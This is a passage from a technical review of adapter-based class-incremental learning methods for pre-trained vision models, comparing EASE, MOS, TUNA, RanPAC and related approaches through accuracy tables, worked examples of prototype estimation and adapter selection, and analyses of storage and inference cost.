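APER and RanPAC train the adapter only on the first task, so a small first task should make it less useful. RanPAC allows a fairly clean test of this because its classifier doesn't depend on how the data is divided into tasks, so almost any effect of the division must come through the adapter. McDonnell and colleagues split the same datasets into 5, 10 and 20 tasks and measured final accuracy.

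| Dataset | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.9 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 63.0 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| OmniBenchmark | 79.6 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.2 |

On ImageNet-R, an adapter trained on 40 classes adds 8.1 points and one trained on ten classes adds 2.7. On ImageNet-A, the adapter helps little until the first task has 40 classes. The size of the first task has almost no effect on OmniBenchmark, but that task has roughly 4,500 images even in the 20-task split. APER follows the same pattern on ImageNet-R, with 67.95% after ten tasks and 64.33% after 40. Later tests of APER use 100-task sequences, which give it even less data to learn from.

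Which classes come first seems to matter little, at least within a single dataset. Panos and colleagues varied the first task on a small-data version of CIFAR-100, using EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, with adapters that rescale and shift its activations. Each first task had ten classes of one kind. The final accuracy was 66.1% when the model started with fish and aquatic mammals, 66.2% with electrical devices and furniture, and 67.9% with vehicles, compared with 57.4% without adaptation. In another of their experiments, a first task of 20 classes led to 70.9%. Starting with classes of one kind may therefore still lower accuracy, though the smaller number of classes could also explain the difference.

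The evidence on larger shifts is mixed. On VTAB, where each task comes from a different visual domain, RanPAC scores 92.2% with or without its adapter. Zhou and colleagues built a similar test from DomainNet, which shows objects in six styles such as photographs, sketches and clip art. Each of the test's five tasks had 69 new classes in one style. The first-task adapter raised accuracy on this test from SimpleCIL's 58.14% to 66.90%.

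Their results were the opposite on Office-Home, which shows the same 65 classes in four styles, one per task, and so tests new styles without new classes. SimpleCIL scored 75.85%, APER with an adapter scored 63.73%, and a version of APER that only rescales and shifts the backbone's activations scored 83.14%. Whether adapting to the first style helps with later ones evidently depends on the module as well as the data. Panos and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable if, for example, natural images come first and pictures of numbers follow.

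Even when the domain stays the same, adapting only on the first task can leave a lot unlearned. On SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers, the method of Panos and colleagues reached 75.9%, compared with 39.9% without adaptation and 93.1% with adaptation on all the classes at once. On CIFAR-100 with its full training set, the corresponding scores were 73.8%, 68.2% and 78.2%.

### What further training has to beat

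If the first task teaches too little, the adapter can be trained on later tasks too. Zhou and colleagues tried this with APER on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, training the adapter on the first task, the first two, and so on up to all ten. Stopping after the first gave the best final accuracy. However, the prototypes of old classes still described the features from before the later training, so the lower accuracy could reflect either worse features or just outdated prototypes. A relevant 2026 rerun of a frozen first-task adapter is described below with the shared-adapter methods.

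A method that keeps training risks forgetting, so it should at least beat one that doesn't keep training, but several have failed to. Panos and colleagues tested one such method, which trains the whole network with a weight penalty and corrects its prototypes for estimated drift. It finished at 32.4% on CIFAR-100, while their unadapted network reached 68.2%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, L2P and DualPrompt, which learn small sets of extra input vectors called prompts throughout the sequence, finished at 79.93% and 81.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly below SimpleCIL's 81.26%.

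SimpleCIL is too weak to be the only baseline. A new method that beats it may owe the gain to a better classifier, and RanPAC gains a lot that way with no further feature learning. TUNA, Wang and colleagues' own method, trains a separate adapter for every task and reaches 90.74% on CIFAR-100, only 0.12 points above RanPAC. McDonnell and colleagues found that changing the random seed can move RanPAC's accuracy by about one point even with the same class order, so this difference is too small to show that the later adapters helped. TUNA's lead of 2.96 points on ImageNet-A is harder to attribute to chance.

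CIFAR-100 also leaves little room for improvement. In tests by McDonnell and colleagues, fine-tuning the whole network on all the classes together, which class-incremental methods are not allowed to do, reached 93.8%, 1.6 points above RanPAC. On ImageNet-R it reached 86.6%, more than eight points above RanPAC, so a method that learns useful features from later tasks is more likely to show a gain there.

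## One adapter per task, all consulted together: EASE

APER and RanPAC stop learning features after the first task. EASE (expandable subspace ensemble) keeps learning them by training a new adapter for each task. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and researchers usually compare new adapter methods with it. Its adapters form a flat collection, with no record of which tasks are related.

The idea comes from DER, an earlier method that trains a whole new backbone for each task and joins the features from all the backbones. DER needs stored images to train a classifier on the joined features. EASE uses an adapter in place of each new backbone and prototypes in place of the trained classifier, so it needs no stored images.

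For task b, EASE creates an adapter A_b and trains it on the task's images together with a temporary linear classifier. It then discards the classifier and freezes the adapter. To describe an image x, EASE runs the backbone once with each adapter and joins the results end to end:

Φ(x) = [φ(x; A_1), φ(x; A_2), …, φ(x; A_b)]

Here φ(x; A_1) is the vector of 768 features that the backbone produces with the first adapter in place. After 20 tasks, Φ(x) has 15,360 numbers.

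### What freezing guarantees

The backbone and A_1 stay frozen after the first task, so φ(x; A_1) is the same for a given image after task 20 as after task 1. A cat prototype computed with A_1 therefore never needs to be recomputed. Weight penalties and distillation limit changes to the features but don't prevent them entirely.

Although the old adapters and their features are guaranteed to stay the same, an old image can still get a different label, because each new task adds 768 numbers to Φ(x) and more classes to choose from. *MoTE* (Li, Wu and Ji, 2025) joined the outputs of frozen adapters on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and found that accuracy on old tasks fell as adapters accumulated. The paper attributes this to the effect of each new adapter on the representation of old images, but some of the drop must also come from the growing number of classes.

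Freezing also doesn't make scores from different adapters comparable, because no adapter trains on both cats and cows. This is a problem when EASE combines the scores.

### Prototypes for classes whose images are gone

To classify with Φ(x), EASE needs a prototype of every class under every adapter. Suppose the first task contains cats and dogs and the second contains lions and trucks. During the second task, EASE can run the lion and truck images through both adapters, but it no longer has the cat and dog images, so it cannot compute prototypes for those two classes under A_2.

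| Classes | Under A_1 | Under A_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | Computed in task 1 | Missing |
| Lion, truck | Computed in task 2 | Computed in task 2 |

The number of missing prototypes grows with each new task, because the classes of each task lack prototypes under all later adapters. With 20 tasks and 20 adapters, prototypes are missing for 190 of the 400 task-adapter combinations. A class from the first task has a computed prototype under only one adapter, while a class from the last task has one under all 20.

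EASE fills the gaps by assuming that classes which resemble each other under an old adapter also do so under a new one. It first computes the cosine similarity s_ij between old class i and each new class j under the old adapter, where both have prototypes. A softmax turns these similarities into weights:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The estimate for the old class under the new adapter is the weighted average of the new classes' prototypes there:

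p̂_i = Σ_j w_ij p_j

For example, suppose the cat's prototype under A_1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the lion's and 0.1 with the truck's. Their exponentials are 2.46 and 1.11, so the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31. If the lion's prototype under A_2 is (4, 0) and the truck's is (0, 4), the estimate for the cat is (2.76, 1.24).

The truck hardly resembles a cat but supplies almost a third of the estimate. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and EASE does not scale them up before the softmax, so no weight can be more than about 7.4 times another. The blending gets worse with more classes. If a task has 20 new classes, one with a cosine of 0.9 and 19 with 0.1, the similar class gets only about 10% of the weight, and the estimate is close to the plain average of all 20 prototypes. Estimates for cats and dogs would both lie near that average, so they would give EASE little help in telling the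 two apart.

Even so, the blending seems to have almost no effect on accuracy. In *Supplementary Material for Expandable Subspace Ensemble for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) stored 20 images of each old class and computed the missing prototypes from those. With ten tasks, final accuracy was 76.08% on ImageNet-R and 87.79% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.17% and 87.76% using the estimates. The researchers conclude that the estimates work well. The results may also be close because these prototypes, which EASE gives a low weight, have little influence on the predictions.

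Worse estimates do lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared their similarity weighting with linear regression and with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Similarity weighting | Optimal transport | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 58.5 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
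| ObjectNet | 61.4 | 60.9 | 58.3 |

The 77.3% on ImageNet-R differs from the 76.17% above, so the two experiments probably used different splits, and only figures in the same row can be safely compared. Similarity weighting scores highest each time, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Zhou and colleagues also tried averaging the features of individual new images instead of class prototypes, but this did slightly worse, even with 200 images.

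*LSA-PAST* (2026), a method for learning new combinations of known concepts, estimates where old classes' prototypes would lie in a new adapter's feature space. It runs the current images through both an old adapter and the new one, fits a map from the old adapter's features to the new one's, and applies that map to the old prototypes. The estimate can therefore use how the features of many images change between adapters, but it still assumes that old classes would change in the same way as the new ones.

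### Giving each class's own adapter more weight

EASE could add up a class's similarities under all the adapters equally. However, each adapter is best at separating the classes it trained on. Zhou and colleagues plotted the features of ten ImageNet-R classes under two adapters, each trained on five of them. Each adapter separated its own five clearly and the other five poorly. EASE therefore counts a class's own adapter fully and multiplies the rest by α = 0.1. For a class c from task b, the score is

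score(c) = s_b(c) + α Σ_{i≠b} s_i(c)

where s_i(c) is the similarity between the image's features and the class's prototype under adapter i. Here are made-up similarities for a cat image after three tasks:

| Class | Under A_1 | Under A_2 | Under A_3 | Equal weights | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (task 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Cow (task 2) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.74 |

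Equal weights give the wrong label, cow, and reweighting corrects it. But the decision now depends mostly on comparing the cat's 0.8 under A_1 with the cow's 0.6 under A_2. Suppose every similarity under A_2 were 0.2 higher. With equal weights, both totals would rise by 0.2 and the ranking would stay the same. With α = 0.1, the cow's score would rise by 0.2 and the cat's by only 0.02, so the cow would win, 0.94 to 0.92. Training does not prevent such a shift, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores within a task.

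On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, Zhou and colleagues started with class means on the unadapted backbone and added EASE's parts one at a time. They first added the adapters and scored each class using only its own task's adapter (equivalent to α = 0). Next they filled in the missing prototypes and weighted all adapters equally (α = 1). Finally they set α to 0.1. Accuracy rose at each step, so the other adapters help but should count for less than a class's own.

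In runs with ten tasks, average accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 82.9% as α varied from 0.01 to 0.5 and the adapter's bottleneck from 8 to 128. But the effect of a fixed α depends on the number of tasks. At α = 0.1 with five tasks, the other adapters have a combined weight of 0.4, compared with 1 for the class's own adapter. The two are equal at 11 tasks, and at 40 tasks the others have a combined weight of 3.9.

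### Scores that were never trained against each other

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRL* that tasks trained separately have no common reference point for their scores. They replaced the usual softmax loss with one that pushes the correct class's score above a fixed threshold and the other classes' scores below it, using the same threshold for every task. Changing only this loss raised EASE's final accuracy from 55.04% to 58.85% on ImageNet-A and from 93.55% to 94.57% on VTAB.

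These gains fit the explanation but do not prove it. The same change improved APER by 0.4 points on ImageNet-A and 2.7 on VTAB, although APER trains only one adapter and so has no second set of scores to align. The new loss must therefore also improve the features. EASE gained much more than APER on ImageNet-A, which suggests that poorly aligned scores are part of the problem.

Rescaling the scores after training was not enough in a related design. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, studied a model with one shared feature extractor and a separate classifier for each task. They standardized each classifier's top score using its mean and spread on that classifier's own training images. This changed accuracy by −0.79 to +0.35 points across five datasets.

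Telling the same model which task each image came from corrected about 80% of its errors on average. Some of this improvement is expected, since the model then has far fewer classes to choose from. It also shows that the features usually contained enough information to find the right class within the task. Each classifier had never seen images from other tasks, and some of those images got high scores from features that are rare in images from its own task. Rescaling all of a classifier's scores cannot fix this. Methods that choose one adapter for each image, covered in the next section, try to identify the task more directly.

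### EASE against APER and RanPAC

Zhou and colleagues compared EASE with APER and SimpleCIL on seven datasets, using the backbone pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. One of the datasets, CUB, contains photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows final accuracy in percent and EASE's lead over APER in points.

| Dataset | Tasks | SimpleCIL | APER | EASE | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB | 5 | 84.38 | 84.35 | 93.55 | 9.20 |
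| ImageNet-R | 40 | 54.55 | 64.33 | 70.58 | 6.25 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 48.91 | 49.37 | 55.04 | 5.67 |
| ObjectNet | 20 | 53.59 | 55.24 | 57.86 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 81.26 | 85.15 | 85.80 | 0.65 |
| OmniBenchmark | 10 | 73.15 | 74.37 | 74.85 | 0.48 |
| CUB | 20 | 86.73 | 86.73 | 86.81 | 0.08 |

The table uses a single random class order. Since changing the seed can change RanPAC's accuracy by about a point, the last three leads are too small to count as evidence for separate adapters. The ImageNet-R result is more reliable because Zhou and colleagues repeated the ten-task version with five seeds, and EASE stayed clearly ahead of APER and three prompt methods. On that split, EASE also finished at 76.17%, above four replay methods that stored 20 images per class, the best of which, FOSTER, reached 74.48%.

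On CUB, the first-task adapter does not improve on SimpleCIL either, so there was little reason to expect more from 19 further adapters. *Adapter Merging with Centroid Prototype Mapping for Scalable Class-Incremental Learning*, which introduces the merging method ACMap, reports that the prototypes of early CUB classes hardly move as the merged adapter changes. Training seems to change the features of bird images only slightly. On OmniBenchmark, APER's first task already has about 9,000 images from 30 varied classes, which may be enough to learn most of what an adapter can add.

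The table omits RanPAC, which is a stronger baseline than APER. Zhan and colleagues list it at 62.17% on ImageNet-A, seven points above EASE, and at 91.92% on VTAB, 1.6 points below. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, RanPAC scores 90.62%, almost five points above EASE. RanPAC trains one adapter and EASE trains one per task, so on two of these three datasets a better classifier improved accuracy more than all the extra adapters did. The two ideas could be combined, but the missing prototypes would make that difficult. Ridge regression requires a measure of how features vary together across images of all classes, and EASE has no old images from which to compute this under a new adapter.

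### Why distinct domains may favour separate adapters

EASE has its largest lead on VTAB, whose five tasks come from different visual domains in a fixed order. APER trains its adapter only on the first domain, aerial scenes, and finishes 0.03 points below SimpleCIL, so this training evidently did not help with the other domains. Zhou and colleagues name large gaps between domains as a limitation of APER. EASE trains a separate adapter for each task, so it can learn features for pets without disturbing those it learned for aerial scenes.

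EASE's comparisons across adapters should also be less error-prone when tasks come from distinct domains. Flowers and satellite images look so different that a small mismatch between two adapters' scores will rarely change the label. But when 200 bird species are divided among 20 tasks, many images closely resemble species in other tasks. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found more confusion between tasks whose images had more similar features.

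However, most of EASE's lead over APER on VTAB can be achieved without a separate adapter for each task, since RanPAC comes within 1.6 points of EASE. RanPAC does just as well on VTAB without any adapter, so domain-specific features are needed to explain at most a small part of the lead.

VTAB's uneven class sizes also make its results harder to interpret, because about half of the training images belong to the satellite task. ACMap, which averages the adapters' weights into one adapter, finished at 87.56% on the usual VTAB split, six points below EASE, and its accuracy dropped when the satellite task arrived. In the ACMap paper's experiment with the same number of images in all five tasks, the two methods performed almost identically. Separate adapters may therefore have protected EASE from one oversized task more than from the differences between domains. A controlled test of mixed domains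 appears below with the shared-adapter methods.

### Storage and forward passes

Adapter storage grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but prototype storage grows with the square of that number. Each class needs 768 values for every adapter, and each task adds both classes and an adapter. With five classes per task, T tasks need 5T × T × 768 prototype values. The table assumes that EASE stores all of them, including the estimated ones.

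| Tasks | Adapter parameters | Prototype values | Passes per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 million | 0.4 million | 10 |
| 20 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million | 20 |
| 40 | 11.8 million | 6.1 million | 40 |
| 100 | 29.5 million | 38.4 million | 100 |

From 77 tasks on, the prototypes take more space than the adapters. At 100 tasks, they total about 68 million numbers together, almost 80% of the backbone's size. RanPAC's matrix G is larger, with 100 million entries, but it does not grow with the number of tasks.

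Computation at test time is the larger burden. The adapters are small, but each one changes the vectors that enter the next block, so EASE must rerun nearly the whole backbone for every adapter. *Adapter Merging with Centroid Prototype Mapping for Scalable Class-Incremental Learning* reports inference times after 40 tasks on ImageNet-R. SimpleCIL took 22.6 seconds, APER, which makes two passes per image, took 44.1, and EASE took 916.5, about 40 times as long as SimpleCIL.

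During training, EASE runs each new task's images through the old adapters as well as the new one to compute prototypes. Over 20 tasks, this takes 210 passes, each over one task's data. Training the adapters takes 400 passes, at 20 per task, and each of those requires more computation because it includes computing gradients. Zhou and colleagues found that EASE still took less total time than L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R.

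Two methods avoid EASE's repeated passes at test time. *One Adapter for All* (2026) trains a new adapter for each task, as EASE does, then merges the adapters so that each test image needs only one pass. Zhan and colleagues keep the adapters separate but connect them in parallel branches beside the backbone, so a single pass produces the features for every task. Their network needs about 0.62 million parameters per task, roughly twice as many as EASE. With the same softmax loss as EASE, it reached 56.05% on ImageNet-A and 93.83% on VTAB, slightly above EASE on both.

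## Choosing an adapter for each image: MOS and TUNA

EASE runs every image through all its adapters and adds up the results. An alternative is to work out which task an image comes from and rely mainly on that task's adapter.

### From task to class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, divide class-incremental learning into these two steps. For an image x and a class j of task k,

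P(class j | x) = P(task k | x) × P(class j | task k, x)

The first factor is task prediction, and the second is within-task prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The probability of a class is a sum over all tasks, but only one term remains because Kim and colleagues assume that no image belongs to two tasks or to two classes of the same task. A photograph of a cat beside a cow breaks this assumption. If a later dataset contains more images of an old class, such as dogs, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as extra data for the old task.

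In the cross-entropy loss, the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log P(class j | x) = −log P(task k | x) − log P(class j | task k, x)

If the within-task loss is at most ε and the task loss is at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.95 within its task and the correct task has a probability of 0.85, the losses are 0.051 and 0.163. They add up to 0.214, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.81.

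Neither loss can be negative, so a small total also requires both to be small. This holds even for a model that never predicts a task explicitly, because summing its probabilities for a task's classes gives a probability for that task.

The same multiplication gives a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose a system labels 95% of images correctly when it has the right adapter and picks the right adapter for 85% of images. If the two kinds of error are independent and a wrong adapter always leads to a wrong label, final accuracy is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%.

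Real systems can do better, partly because both kinds of error may affect the same images. A blurred photograph can be hard to assign to a task and also hard to label within it. If all the within-task errors fell on images given the wrong adapter, accuracy would be 85%. It can be even higher because a wrong adapter doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The adapters share a backbone, and MOS and TUNA can use any adapter's features to predict any class seen so far. A cat image can therefore get the label "cat" even with the adapter trained on cows.

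### Recognizing images from other tasks

To predict the task, a system has to detect when an image is unlike anything a given adapter was trained on, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Kim and colleagues prove that good task prediction gives a good detector for each task, and that good detectors for all the tasks give good task prediction. Dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives the task probabilities. If three detectors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 that an image belongs to their tasks, the task probabilities are 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08.

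An ordinary softmax classifier is poor at detecting images that resemble none of its classes, because its probabilities add up to 1 even for those images.

In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that a detector should also consider the other tasks. In their example, each image has a single feature, whose values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for one task, and mean 0 and variance 0.01 for all other tasks. The first task's density is highest at 0, but the density of the other tasks is ten times as high there. An image with the value 1 is less typical of the first task than one with the value 0, but it almost certainly belongs to that task. Their method, TPL, therefore compares the two densities. It estimates the density of the other tasks from stored images, which the exemplar-free rule forbids.

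### From prompt keys to MOS

L2P, one of the prompt methods in the earlier comparisons, keeps a pool of prompts, each with a trainable key vector. The frozen backbone first computes the image's features, and L2P picks the prompts whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to those features. It then runs the image through the backbone again with the chosen prompts added to the input. Its successor, CODA-Prompt, blends prompts using learned weights instead of picking a few.

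*MOS* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways key matching goes wrong. Training on a new task may select old prompts and retrain them, which mixes up old and new modules. Keys for later tasks also don't exist while the model trains on earlier ones, so the keys may fit the features poorly at test time.

MOS, short for "model surgery", has no keys. It trains one adapter per task and stores one prototype per class, computed with the adapter of the class's own task. To classify an image, it takes these steps:

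1. Compute the image's features with the first task's adapter, A_1, and find the most similar prototype among all classes.
2. Look up the task of that class and switch to its adapter.
3. Classify the image again with the new adapter. If the predicted class belongs to that adapter's task, stop. Otherwise, switch to the adapter of the newly predicted task and repeat this step.
4. Add the class scores from A_1 to those from the final adapter and choose the highest total.

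For example, A_1 might label a cat image "cow", a class from task 5. With A_5, the closest prototype might be "cat", from task 2. If A_2 also gives "cat", the search ends. But if A_5 had given "cow" again, the search would have ended with the wrong adapter, because the published rule stops when an adapter predicts a class from its own task. An image could also alternate between two adapters forever, since the rule has no other stopping condition.

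These comparisons mix features from different adapters. In the example, MOS compares the cat's features under A_1 with a cow prototype computed under A_5. To keep such features comparable, MOS pulls each new adapter towards the average of the earlier ones:

A_b = (1 − α) Â_b + α × (mean of A_1 to A_{b−1})

Â_b is the new adapter after a training step, and α is 0.1. If one of its weights is 0.50 and the earlier adapters' mean is 0.10, the weight becomes 0.46. MOS repeats this after every training step, so the new adapter keeps only the differences from the mean that training continues to reinforce. The earlier adapters stay frozen, so the averaging does not change them. Averaging is meant to make choosing the wrong adapter for an image less harmful, because even the wrong adapter then produces fairly similar features.

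### Picking the most confident adapter

TUNA, the method of Wang and colleagues, runs each image through all the task adapters and selects the one with the lowest prediction entropy. The entropy of a set of class probabilities is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. It is 0.39 for probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.08 for 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. TUNA would therefore choose the adapter that produced the first set.

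Wang and colleagues tested this idea with ten adapters each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and found that more confident predictions (those with lower entropy) were more often correct. But this doesn't show how often the most confident adapter is the one trained on the image's task.

A wrong adapter can produce a confident prediction when an unfamiliar image resembles only one of the adapter's classes. Suppose one task includes golden retrievers and Labradors, and another includes lions and trucks. For a picture of a golden retriever, the right adapter might give 73% to golden retriever and 27% to Labrador because the breeds look similar, with an entropy of 0.58. The other adapter might give 99.9% to lion, because the dog looks far more like a lion than a truck. Its entropy is about 0.01, so TUNA would select it.

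Wang and colleagues show examples of such errors from ImageNet-R, in which task-specific adapters label a golden retriever as a lion and a peacock as an ostrich.

Predicting the task by entropy also predates TUNA. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier methods that did this, and report that their own methods, which use out-of-distribution detectors, performed far better. Those systems did not use TUNA's pre-trained backbone and adapters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well entropy works in TUNA.

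### Keeping adapters apart, then merging them

MOS pulls adapters towards each other, but TUNA pushes them apart. While training the adapter for task t, it adds a penalty to the classification loss:

L_orth = Σ_{i<t} ‖W_up^t (W_up^i)ᵀ‖₁

In each block, W_up has 16 rows of 768 numbers, and the adapter's correction to the backbone is a weighted sum of these rows. The penalty adds up the absolute dot products between the rows of the new adapter and those of every earlier one. If these dot products are all zero, the new adapter's corrections are at right angles to all earlier corrections. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) add 0.6 to the penalty, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) add nothing.

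Wang and colleagues use the penalty to make each adapter learn distinct features. Freezing already keeps old adapters from changing. On ObjectNet, applying the penalty only to W_up worked better than applying it only to W_down or to both. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 48 fully orthogonal adapters with 16 independent rows each, so in a 100-task sequence some adapters would have to overlap unless they used fewer directions.

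Liu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning*, object that adapters are already small, and that restricting their weights further makes new tasks harder to learn. Their method, SGDS, drops the penalty and instead controls which of an adapter's inputs are active. A new class tends to use the same inputs as old classes if it resembles them, and inputs they rarely used if it doesn't. They report gains of up to 1.19 points over earlier methods. Because SGDS also adds a new way of controlling inputs, these gains don't show that the penalty was harmful.

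TUNA also merges its task adapters into one "universal" adapter, meant to capture features useful across tasks. For each weight, it adds the values from all the adapters and keeps the sign of the sum. It then takes the value of largest magnitude with that sign. Suppose three adapters have the values 0.6, 0.5 and −0.9 for the same weight. The sum is 0.2, which is positive, so the merged weight is 0.6, the larger of the two positive values. A plain average would be 0.07.

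Averaging shrinks the merged weights when adapters disagree, and taking the largest value prevents this. However, a small change in one adapter can then change the result abruptly. If the second value were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the sum would be −0.1 and the merged weight would jump to −0.9. The rule also merges W_down and W_up separately, although an adapter's effect depends on how the two work together. The merging step uses no images, so it does not check whether the merged adapter produces useful features.

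TUNA makes its final prediction by adding the universal adapter's class scores to the selected adapter's. This can correct a mistake by the selected adapter. Given an image of a golden retriever, the selected adapter might score "lion" slightly above "golden retriever". If the universal adapter scores "golden retriever" much higher than "lion", the correct label can have the higher total.

### Training the classifier on synthetic features

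Both methods also protect the classifier by replaying synthetic features. After each task, TUNA stores the mean and variance of every new class's features and replays these statistics during later tasks. The appendix to *MOS* (2024) describes a similar procedure in more detail. For each class c, MOS stores the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how the features vary together. Before each test, it trains the classifier on synthetic features drawn from the normal distribution N(μ_c, Σ_c), using five batches per class, or 240 feature vectors at the batch size of 48.

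Unlike freezing the adapters, training on these features counters recency bias and lets the classifier learn some of the missing boundaries between tasks, as training on stored images does.

*Dynamic Integration of Task-Specific Adapters for Class Incremental Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this kind of replay because the artificial features drift further from the real ones as new tasks arrive. Frozen adapters largely avoid this drift, but a normal distribution may still fit the real features poorly. If MOS selects the wrong adapter for a cat image, the classifier also receives features unlike the cat features it trained on.

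The statistics can take up far more space than the adapters. A full covariance matrix for 768 features has 589,824 entries, so storing one for each of 100 classes takes about 59 million. Because each matrix is symmetric, storing half of it is enough, but that still leaves 29.5 million entries, five times the size of 20 adapters.

SLCA, which has no task-specific modules, suggests how much replay can contribute. It fine-tunes the whole backbone at a low learning rate and trains its classifier on synthetic features. Its final accuracy is 88.55% on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks and 77.00% on ImageNet-R in ten, within a point of MOS on both. The published ablations of MOS and TUNA never remove replay, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy comes from separate adapters.

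### Accuracy, ablations and cost

The table shows final accuracy in percent, as Wang and colleagues report it for the backbone pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 85.80 | 76.17 | 55.04 |
| MOS | 89.25 | 77.93 | 56.22 |
| RanPAC | 90.62 | 77.94 | 61.82 |
| TUNA | 90.74 | 79.42 | 64.78 |

MOS beats EASE on all three datasets but never beats RanPAC, which trains only one adapter. Sun and colleagues left RanPAC out of their main comparison. They describe MOS as the best method on all seven of their datasets, although EASE scores higher on VTAB in their results (93.55% against 92.79%). They also list MOS at 59.12% on ImageNet-A, which is 2.9 points above the figure in the table here but still below RanPAC.

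TUNA has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over RanPAC on ImageNet-R is only 1.5 points. TUNA's own score varies by as much between tables, since Wang and colleagues list it at 80.95% in a separate comparison with replay methods, on what they label as the same ImageNet-R split and backbone. Outside ImageNet-A, TUNA's largest published lead over MOS is on ObjectNet, with 66.32% against 63.62%, but TUNA may have been tested on ten tasks and MOS on 20, which is harder. Wang and colleagues label the split as ten tasks, yet their scores for MOS and EASE are identical to those that Sun and colleagues report for 20.

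Both papers test their components by adding them one at a time, and report the results as curves instead of exact figures. For MOS on ImageNet-R, Sun and colleagues started with the first task's adapter alone, then added the averaged task adapters, the self-correcting search and the first adapter's scores, in that order. Each addition raised accuracy. They also show images whose predictions the search corrected, including one whose true class was not among the first adapter's top five predictions. These examples show that the search can recover from a wrong first prediction, but not how often it does.

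Wang and colleagues tested TUNA on ImageNet-A, starting with a baseline that ran all the task adapters and took the highest class score from any of them. Choosing one adapter by entropy did better. The orthogonality penalty and the universal adapter each brought a further gain. Combining the universal adapter with the selected one did better than using either alone.

TUNA needs a lot of computation at test time because it must run every adapter before comparing their entropies. With T tasks, it needs T passes through the backbone plus one for the universal adapter, so 20 tasks require 21 passes, one more than EASE. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation. MOS needs one pass with A_1 and one for each further adapter it tries, so the number of passes depends on how soon the search settles, not directly on the number of tasks. Measured energy use appears below with the shared-adapter methods.

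The method of Li, Wang and colleagues uses all the adapters in a single pass instead of choosing between whole passes. In every block, it compares each patch's vector with a learned vector for each task and blends the adapters' outputs accordingly. Using a single pass reduces computation by up to 90%.

### How often selection succeeds

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often their methods choose the right adapter. Li and colleagues, who introduced MoTE, measured how often the class EASE predicts belongs to the right task. With ten tasks, it did for 88.12% of CIFAR-100 images and 77.98% of ImageNet-R images. Zhou and colleagues report only slightly lower final accuracies for EASE, 87.76% and 76.17%. The figures come from different papers, but they suggest that EASE nearly always predicts the right class when it identifies the right task.

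MoTE keeps an adapter only if the class that adapter predicts belongs to the adapter's own task, the same condition that ends the search in MOS. When several adapters pass, MoTE blends their features, giving more weight to those with a high top score and a large lead over the second-highest. With ten tasks, its final accuracy was 88.96% on CIFAR-100 and 76.28% on ImageNet-R, close to EASE on both.

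*Non-Forgetting Knowledge Allocation with Bi-level Competition for Class-Incremental Learning* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing one adapter with blending several. The paper's method, NoFA-BC, trains an adapter for each task and weights the adapters using a ridge regression classifier like RanPAC's. Each adapter's weight is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class in that adapter's task. NoFA-BC then drops the lower-weighted half of the adapters and blends the features from the rest.

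The table gives the average share of the weight that went to the right adapter, and the final accuracy, both in percent. When only the top adapter remains, this share is the selection accuracy.

| Adapters used | ImageNet-R, 40 tasks: share | Accuracy | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks: share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 2.50 | 70.83 | 10.00 | 56.12 |
| All, weighted | 23.14 | 72.43 | 30.61 | 59.45 |
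| Top half, weighted | 33.89 | 72.97 | 35.78 | 60.50 |
| Top one only | 69.24 | 71.03 | 51.28 | 57.63 |
| Right one, given | 100.00 | 95.93 | 100.00 | 84.23 |

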